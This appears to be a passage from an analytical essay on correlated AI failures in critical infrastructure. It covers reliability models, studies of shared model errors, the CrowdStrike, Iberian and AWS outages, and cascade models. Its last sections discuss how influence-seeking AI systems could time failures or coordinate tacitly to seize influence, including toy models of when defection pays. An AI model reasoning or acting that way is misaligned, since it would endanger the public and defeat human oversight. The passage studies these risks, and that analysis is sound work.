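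The last way a flaw can spread is through AI that helps build its successors, for instance by grading their answers or labelling their training data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A grader with a blind spot may therefore reward the same blind spot in the next model. The experiment did not follow a flaw from one generation of models to the next, so it supports only one step of this process.

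### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers can use a simple method called the beta-factor model to estimate how a shared flaw affects a group of backups. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. The parameter β is the share of a system's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other systems in the group.

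Suppose that each of *n* systems fails with probability *p* over some period. The model splits *p* into a shared part, *βp*, and an independent part, (1 − *β*)*p*. All *n* systems can fail in two ways. The shared cause can strike, with probability *βp*, or each system can fail for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

P(all fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The result is approximate because it ignores the small chance that both happen at once. With three systems that each fail 1% of the time, it gives these figures:

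| β | Chance that all three fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as likely |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as likely |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 110 | 9,000 times as likely |

At β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.001 and the independent part less than a millionth, so extra backups add almost no protection. Ten systems would still all fail about once in a thousand periods, the same as three, whereas ten independent systems would practically never all fail. Halving either *p* or β halves the risk.

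The right value of β for AI is unknown. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, yields 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units in safety equipment and 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and valves. A β of 0.1 is therefore at the top of the usual range for equipment. β may be much higher for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) allows values up to 0.999 for digital controls in nuclear plants, where backups often run identical software and so contain identical defects. Copies of one AI model seem closer to this case than to pressure sensors.

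The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every system. Shorthill and colleagues relax this assumption by putting a component into several groups, each with its own β. For example, three utilities might share a model, while only two install updates on the same night. A flaw in the weights would then threaten all three, but a bad update would threaten only those two. The method still needs a β for each group, and these values come largely from expert judgement because data on shared software failures are scarce.

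### How often models make the same mistakes

The closest thing to a measurement of β comes from researchers who gave many language models the same questions. They counted wrong answers rather than wrong goals, so their results are only indirect evidence about misalignment.

The largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues, who used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture matched more often.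 So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The 60% measures how alike the models' failures are when both fail, not how often both fail, so it is not an estimate of β. Planners for an electricity region need both measures. If two neighbouring grids are wrongly prepared for a heatwave but the errors are in opposite directions, one may have power to spare for the other, but neither will if both have their reserves set too low.

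Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about capability with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and accounts for how confident each model is in each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in the same band, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. They don't know why, although harder questions seem to explain little of it.

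If this trend holds, better models could make simultaneous failure more likely even as each model fails less often. For example, if progress cut *p* from 1% to 0.5% but raised β from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that all the systems fail together would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. These figures are invented, and the chance would fall instead if β rose to less than 0.2.

Follow-up work in 2026 measured more directly how often every model fails at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the best available that June, on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

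| Task | Source | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | Kohli | 9 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Open-ended mathematics | Chen | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | Chen | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
| Multiple-choice science | Chen | 52 | 130 | 0% |

Kohli's nine models were each wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one question in the thousand that all nine got wrong, but there were 51. The beta-factor formula then gives a β of about 0.16. Kohli also calculated that the nine models carried as much information as about two independent ones. Some of the overlap must come from hard questions, but when Kohli estimated difficulty from the disagreement among the 100 people, difficulty explained less than 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

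In Chen's mathematics test, the best model missed 16.4% of the questions, and all the other models also missed nearly a third of those. That figure rests on only 17 questions, and some of them may have had a wrong answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Still, an analyst using the correlations between pairs of models would have expected a joint failure rate of about 2%, less than half of what Chen observed. Checking models two at a time can therefore miss much of the risk that a large group will fail together.

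The zero for science seems to come from the multiple-choice format, since at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess right. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions again without answer options, no model answered ten of them correctly. Grid operators rarely choose from a list of given answers, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide, though none of these tests closely resembles dispatching power.

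Forecasting is closer to what utilities already use AI for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so it was rare for every model to fail. An operator who followed the vote would sometimes have rejected a correct answer that only one model gave.

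Operators who plan to have a second AI check the first may find that both make the same mistake. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false statement, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly.

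If two checkers each accept a fraction *p* of false statements and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the fraction they both accept is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving *p* to 10% and leaving *ρ* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Within this range, making checkers more accurate helps more than making them more varied, but some of that gain would be lost if the most accurate models also make the most similar errors.

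None of these studies tested whether models share wrong objectives. Two models could miss the same algebra problems but pursue different objectives, or miss different problems and pursue the same one. Still, the results make it hard to assume that models fail independently just because different companies made them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and receives small files several times a day to help it recognise new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of those files crashed Windows machines around the world. This is the best-measured case of a shared update reaching essential services, though it did not involve misaligned AI.

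CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new type of detection rule. The rule's definition had 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the test rules and the first few rules sent to customers had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. The July file contained a rule with a real condition in field 21. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the rule because the program had been written to expect 21 values. Customers' machines then tried to read the missing value and crashed.

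CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the file had done most of its damage, because staff had to repair each crashed machine by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still broad because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. For a national risk assessment, who uses a product therefore matters more than how many copies exist.

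The most detailed figures are for hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions right after the update at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data, or 34%. The researchers found them because they were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most hospitals' systems came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

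Ordinary faults can explain only a small part of those disruptions. One of the team's two methods, which checked connections to patient records, detected 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. The researchers observed the hospitals from outside and did not measure whether patients were harmed.

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one supplier can put the same flaw into hospitals, banks and airlines within about an hour, without any attack. It isn't evidence about how often AI is misaligned, because CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from the AI in its product. The fault escaped testing, like the one in the obstacle-course experiment, because the conditions that would have exposed it never came up. CrowdStrike's tests always had a wildcard in the last field, and the coin in the experiment always lay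 at the far right.

CrowdStrike knew within minutes that something was wrong because crashed computers are obvious, but a dispatch AI with a wrong objective would keep producing plausible schedules, perhaps for months. CrowdStrike now releases files like the faulty one in stages and watches for trouble before each wider release. This should catch a crash, but an AI that goes wrong only in a heatwave could pass every stage in mild weather. A faulty AI may be easier to replace, however, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the old version for every customer without touching their machines, as OpenAI did. That does not help an operator who runs a copy on site or undo what the model has already done.

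### Whether local differences keep copies apart

A sceptic might say that copies of a model become different systems once operators install them. A grid company and a water utility give the same model different instructions, data, equipment and permissions, so it may misbehave at one and work properly at the other.

Reliability engineering offers good support for this. Shorthill and colleagues point out that a software failure needs both a defect and a trigger, the set of conditions that activates the defect. If backups share a defect but run under different conditions, perhaps only some of them fail. The CrowdStrike outage followed this pattern. Linux and macOS machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that had an older version of Falcon or were offline during those 78 minutes.

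The results in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also support the sceptic. Ali looked for clusters of errors on questions that require the same piece of knowledge. He found none when a single model drew each answer independently, and only a marginal effect across 24 models. This suggests that a gap in a model's knowledge need not cause failures across a whole family of tasks, and that a flaw that causes trouble at a power company may never matter at a water company. But clusters did appear when all the questions came with the same worked examples in the prompt. So if operators copy their supplier's standard prompt instead of writing their own, the prompt itself can become a coupling factor.

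Other evidence suggests that small local changes do little. When Chen put the same questions to one model repeatedly, the correlation between its errors was 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Copies of a model therefore vary by chance, but they are still much more alike than different models are. Kohli tested nine models with three versions of the prompt and two randomness settings, and they still amounted to 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing prompts and settings did not make one model's code more varied. But real operators differ in more than wording, and none of these researchers compared copies of a model used in different utilities.

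Permissions limit what a flawed model can do, but they don't remove the flaw. If one company's copy only gives advice and another's can operate switches, both copies may have the same wrong objective, but only the second can act on it directly.

The sceptic's case is weakest when operators use the same model and the same event can trigger its flaw in all their systems. Three neighbouring grids might train their copies of the dispatch AI on different local data, and each copy might learn to rely on spare capacity from a different import line. This causes no problems on a normal day, but in a heatwave that covers all three regions, each copy relies on imports from neighbours that have no power to spare.

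Local differences would have to be extremely effective to make shared failures negligible. Suppose every failure comes from a flaw in the common weights, and local differences keep 99 out of 100 such failures from reaching all three operators, so β is 0.01. If *p* is 1%, all three still fail together about once in 10,000 periods, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

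## How failures spread between systems, and how far

If the three grids in that heatwave run short together, the failure soon reaches systems that have no AI in them. A mobile phone mast needs electricity, and its batteries may last only a few hours. The grid's operators in turn need communications to see what their substations are doing and to send them instructions. A power cut can therefore come back to the grid through the communications network:

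1. A fault cuts off power to part of a region.
2. Communications equipment there drains its batteries and stops.
3. The control room can no longer see or adjust the substations that used this equipment.
4. Some of those substations overload or shut down.
5. More places lose power, including some with communications equipment, and the sequence repeats.

*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes Italy's 2003 blackout as a loop in which power failures stopped some communications switches, and some substations then lost their control signals and failed too. The loop breaks if any step doesn't happen, for instance because the switches' batteries outlast the power cut or a substation can run safely on its last instruction.

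### Complexity, tight coupling and what AI changes

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties that make such chains hard to prevent. Interactive complexity means that separate faults can combine in unforeseen ways, so the people in charge may not understand what they are seeing. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack in time or capacity, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A large university and a power grid are both complex, but a mistake in one university department can usually wait a few days, while a fault in the grid needs an immediate response.

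Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good their safety devices are. Jackson extends this to AI and expects "normal AI accidents", because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that already had both properties. The theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. It gives no rate, so a grid operator cannot use it to judge whether to expect one such accident a year or one a century.

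AI could make coupling tighter by acting faster. Two automated systems could exchange dozens of adjustments before a dispatcher who noticed a strange reading could reach a neighbouring control room by phone. AI also adds connections that are hard to see. *SoK* points out that a map of cables and pipes leaves out shared models, data and software, any of which can carry a failure from one operator to another. In its example of the grid assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action, other tools reuse the wrong information, which delays containment.

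Automated systems can also react to one another's mistakes. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system compensated for another's fault, which hid the fault from the crew until the aircraft was harder to recover. The study also found that hidden connections could turn backups into a single point of failure. Something similar could happen on a power grid, though cockpit automation differs from dispatch AI. If one region's AI imports more power whenever its neighbour's AI forecasts badly, and does so without alerting anyone, operators may not notice the bad forecasts until the line between the regions is full.

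Speed can also help, because an automatic system that isolates a fault within a second may stop a cascade that a person would be too slow to catch. Whether AI makes cascades worse overall depends on which effect is larger, and no one has measured that for power grids.

### A simple model of a cascade

The simplest model treats failures like infections. Suppose each failure directly causes *R* further failures on average. The first failure causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

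1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The average cascade has 2 failures when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9, but individual cascades vary widely in size. The table assumes that each failure causes others independently and at random (a Poisson distribution).

| *R* | Average number of failures | Cascades that end with the first failure | Cascades that reach 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically none |
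| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | About 1 in 60 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | About 1 in 24 |

At *R* = 0.9, two cascades in five stop at the first failure, but the 1 in 60 that reach 100 failures account for about a third of all failures. An operator could therefore see only small incidents for years and conclude that the system contains failures well. The effect of raising *R* also depends on its starting value. An increase of 0.05 takes the average cascade from 2 failures to 2.2 if *R* was 0.5, but from 10 to 20 if it was 0.9. So if AI tightens coupling slightly, the change could be harmless on a grid with plenty of slack and serious on one already near its limits.

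Connecting two networks can raise *R* even if neither has changed internally. If each power failure causes 0.5 further power failures, and each communications failure causes 0.5 further communications failures, each network on its own averages 2 failures per cascade. If every failure also causes 0.3 failures in the other network, *R* becomes 0.8 and the average rises to 5. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses a more general version of this method, in which different kinds of failure cause one another.

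In real grids, *R* varies, rising when lines are heavily loaded and falling as operators step in. If it goes above 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses public outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US utility. It defends simple random models, arguing that an approximate account of cascades is better than none.

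### When two networks depend on each other

The model above doesn't represent which systems depend on which. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) pairs each node in one network with a node in another, as if every power station needed one particular computer and that computer needed the station. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which cuts off other nodes and disables their partners in turn.

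Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node and *S* the share still working at the end. For random networks,

one network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

two interdependent networks: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The term e^(−*kS*) is the chance that a node has no link to the part that still works. In the paired case a node needs such a link in both networks, which is why the bracket is squared. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

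| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network breaks down gradually and fails completely only after losing 75% of its nodes. The interdependent pair collapses suddenly after losing about 39%, with nearly a third of it still working just before it fails completely. By a standard rule of network design, a single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random damage better than one whose links are spread evenly. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this rule can reverse in interdependent networks, where such hubs increase fragility.

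The model's assumption of complete dependence is unrealistic, because many substations have batteries or can run without instructions for a while. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a later result by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, who found that weakening the coupling turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. This is encouraging for operators because even partial independence can change how a system fails.

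The model also leaves out how electricity flows. It counts a power station as working if it has a connection, but current divides among all paths, so when one line disconnects, its load shifts at once to others, which may then overload. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, conclude that any study of power and communications together has to include these flows. They also designed a control method that first identifies unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that no line overloads and the surviving communications equipment stays on. In many of their simulated scenarios, it preserved nearly as much service as possible.

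That method needs communications to work, so connecting the networks can be a benefit as well as a danger. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) argues that more interdependency can make cascades less likely. Whether a connection does more good than harm depends partly on what happens when it fails. A dispatch AI, for example, adds another way for failures to spread if power stations shut down when it stops sending instructions.

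### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The investigation did not trace the blackout to AI. An expert panel of 49 members set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found several interacting causes and no single root cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the final sequence:

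| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. Generators disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. But some of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

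Several earlier conditions had left little margin. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. That morning, operators had followed an agreed procedure that calmed some oscillations on the grid but raised the voltage. This is what Perrow meant by complexity, since a correct response to one problem contributed to another.

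The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal were built for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance. They did disconnect customers, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The blackout also provides one reason for more automation. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

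In the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission system was back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00. The Spanish grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). A small part of south-west France lost power briefly, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe.

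### The AWS outage of October 2025

Six months later, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, spread through software instead of power lines. It too began with an ordinary fault, not a misaligned AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two automated programs that updated internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program, running unusually late, wrote an old list of addresses over a new one. The other program, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. This left the database's address in the Northern Virginia region blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and the automation could not repair it.

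Engineers restored the address at 2:25 am, but by then the failure had spread. The system that manages the servers behind the virtual machines AWS rents out uses the database to keep renewing a kind of lease on each server, and many leases had lapsed. When the database returned, so many servers needed new leases that the requests timed out before the system could finish them, then rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work, restarted parts of the system and had all the leases back by 5:28 am.

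New machines then started up before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks marked them as faulty and removed them from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, which triggered another safeguard that took working equipment out of service. The errors stopped after engineers turned that safeguard off at 9:36 am.

The main disruption ended at 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. The original fault had ended at 2:25 am, after little more than two and a half hours. If an AI had caused that fault, removing the AI at that point would still have left nearly twelve hours of disruption.

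InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and people who phoned companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or dead air. One AWS product failed for some customers in every region of the world because a defect made it depend on a service in Virginia. Woods calls this a "wide swath" outage, in which one breakdown disables many services that seem unrelated to it. But virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies.

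### The case that most failures stay small

A sceptic can point out that both cascades stopped. Infrastructure combines equipment from different decades and suppliers, and much of it is too old or too simple for an AI to control. A mechanical relay with no network connection will cut off an overloaded line whatever a dispatch AI has planned. Hospitals have generators, and water towers supply water for a time after the pumps stop. In the simple model, these features keep *R* low.

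This is probably right about most failures, and a fault in one AI does not have to bring down everything connected to it. But protective devices can also help to spread a cascade, as they did in Spain. Each generator that protected itself made conditions worse for the others, and many had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. At AWS, a safeguard removed capacity that customers needed.

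Protective devices also would not react to a dispatch plan that stays within every limit but leaves too little in reserve, and varied equipment offers less protection if one AI model plans for all of it. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for sudden local faults and weaker for slow errors that reduce reserves everywhere.

### From a regional outage to extinction

A cascade that gets past these defences is still far from threatening civilisation, because each step up in severity requires more safeguards to fail.

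| Outcome | What it would mean | What else would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | A large area loses a service for hours or days | Local protection |
| National emergency | Most of a country goes without power, water or communications for weeks | Repairs, backup supplies and help from neighbours |
| Civilisational collapse | Most countries lose much of their ability to govern, produce and trade, and do not soon regain it | Recovery almost everywhere, including in places the cascade did not reach |
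| Extinction | Nobody survives | Every remaining community's means of staying alive |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each of these steps needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could cause a serious outage is not evidence that the outage would become permanent. They describe two ways for a crisis to deepen. The first is feedback, for example when a communications failure slows the repair crews and the delay prolongs the failure. The second is loss of coordination, where a country may still have engineers, fuel and spare parts but be unable to get them to the right place.

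It is much harder to explain how a national emergency would become a collapse. Spain and Portugal could reconnect to neighbours that still had power, and a country in a longer emergency could usually import food, equipment and expertise. A cascade would cause lasting collapse only if it, or something else, also disabled most of the countries that could help.

A power failure could kill enormous numbers of people, but extinction would need a further cause, because people live in very different places and some depend little on electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over their future. That could happen gradually, without any cascade.

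Sienicki and Sienicki express the risk by this route as *p*(1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids any permanent loss of this kind. They give no estimates for either, but with invented values of 10% for *p* and 99% for *Q*, the risk is 0.1%. Someone can therefore take a catastrophe seriously and still think extinction very unlikely.

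RAND's work puts plausible incidents near the bottom of the table. Jackson describes scenarios that he and a colleague, Frelinger, drew up in 2025 by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The damage ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, but even the largest scenarios fell well short of a national or global catastrophe. Such analogies are a sensible starting point, but they will miss anything without a precedent. Jackson is more concerned that many moderate incidents could add up to a very large cost.

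### What experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause harm between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, with examples for each:

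| Level | Infrastructure | Casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Localised power cut | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | City-wide power cut | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Several cities without power, or a nationwide internet blackout | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
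| 5. Catastrophic | Several countries without power | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in those five years, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" mitigations, meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

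| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are high, but "catastrophe" covers very different events. The Iberian blackout arguably meets the infrastructure example for level 5 because it left two countries without power, although nearly everyone had electricity again within a day. Some experts may have been thinking of an event like that, and others of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent.

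The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and each rated only risks in their own fields. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Because the definitions differ so much, the gap between the survey and tournament estimates doesn't show which group is better calibrated.

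The 24 figures also cannot be added together to get the probability of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks. The panel was not asked to estimate that probability. The 9% for misalignment covers all the ways it could cause any kind of harm on the scale, including financial loss and damage to democracy. A catastrophe in which a misaligned AI sets off a cascade through infrastructure is only one of these, so on the panel's figures its probability by 2030 is at most 9% with mitigations, and probably much lower.

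## Whether a misaligned AI could time or coordinate failures

Nobody timed the failures in the last two sections to cause more damage. A system with goals of its own might behave well until failure served those goals, and timing alone could make a rare failure much worse. Suppose a grid is dangerously short of power on five days a year. A random failure has about a 1 in 73 chance of falling on one of those days, but a system that waits for one raises that chance to 100%.

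Accidental failures also cluster. If three AIs that dispatch power on neighbouring grids each count on the others' spare capacity, they would fail together in a heatwave, when none has any to spare, without any of them planning it. A failure at the worst moment is therefore weak evidence that an AI chose the moment.

To time a failure, a misaligned AI would need a goal that the failure serves, enough knowledge of its situation to recognise the right moment, and enough authority to act. To coordinate failures, it would also need other systems to act with it.

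### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described how many AI systems could turn on the society that relies on them. The argument has six premises:

1. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours. Some of what it finds may be influence-seeking, which means that it tends to expand the system's control over money, people or equipment.
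2. An influence-seeking system does well in training and early use, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Favouring systems that seem trustworthy does not weed it out.
3. Society relies on AI for more and more, including law enforcement, government and the armed forces.
4. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together.
5. Past that point, influence-seeking systems stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.
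6. A shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, sets off the first failures, and these spread.

On this argument, people permanently lose control because the systems that remain after the shock are too sophisticated to remove. Recovery would first become impossible during the shock, when society is weakest.

The last premise combines two mechanisms. In the first, a shock pushes AI systems into conditions unlike their training, and they malfunction. This is the accidental kind of shared failure, which requires no hidden goal. In the second, systems that could keep working stop cooperating because cooperation no longer serves their goals. Only the second mechanism involves timing, and it is more speculative.

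Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it "very plausible" that training would produce them by default. The post also predicts smaller failures first, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. These would serve as warnings, but if society fixed every small failure quickly, there might never be a medium-sized one that provoked a larger response. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

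Some commenters doubted the first two premises. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than simply doing the task, so training that penalises computation could partly suppress it. Tobias Baumann pointed out that companies and other organisations already seek influence, and that societies usually limit them to some degree.

### Why the most influential systems might hold back

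Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed the fifth premise in a comment under Christiano's post. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared such a catastrophe to a coup by every world leader at once. The world might not recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and make commitments that bind them afterwards.

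Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that a system might still prefer a catastrophe if it expected people to take back its influence. Dai also thought that such a breakdown could happen without especially strong coordination. Dai's example was China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords in a correlated "military commander failure". In Dai's view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they would gain nothing from them.

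Suppose an AI system expects to keep influence *b* by behaving well and would have influence *g* after a successful catastrophe. If a failed attempt would leave it with no influence, trying to cause a catastrophe increases its influence on average only if its chance of success is above *b/g*.

| System | Keeps by behaving (*b*) | Gets if it succeeds (*g*) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
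| Minor | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Leading | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Leading, but expects to lose half its influence anyway | 20 | 80 | 25% |

The first two rows support Ngo, since the leading system needs much better odds than the minor one. The third row illustrates Dai's reply. The figures are invented. A system that cared more about avoiding losses than making gains would need better odds in every row.

A second model shows how systems might act together without any agreement. It has ten influence-seeking systems. The first acts if its chance of success is at least 5%, the second needs 10%, and so on up to 50%. Each system that acts weakens society's defences, which adds 5 percentage points to the others' chances. The chance starts at 4%, so no system acts. If a shock raises it to 6%, the first system acts and raises it to 11%, which is enough for the second, and eventually all ten act. They exchange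 no messages or promises and only need to see what is happening.

But if the third system would never join, the first two still act and raise the chance to 16%. The fourth needs 20%, so the process stops there. A few trustworthy systems in the right places could therefore prevent a general breakdown, even if they did nothing to stop the others.

The warlords only partly support Dai's argument. They went on to fight one another for years, so their history is better evidence for a simultaneous breakdown than for a joint takeover. A breakdown alone would still do serious harm to a country that depends on its power grid.

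Ngo answered that coordination seemed difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. After rereading the post, Ngo lowered their probability for the whole scenario because it was too vague. It did not specify whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, or how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time.

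### Which premises carry the argument

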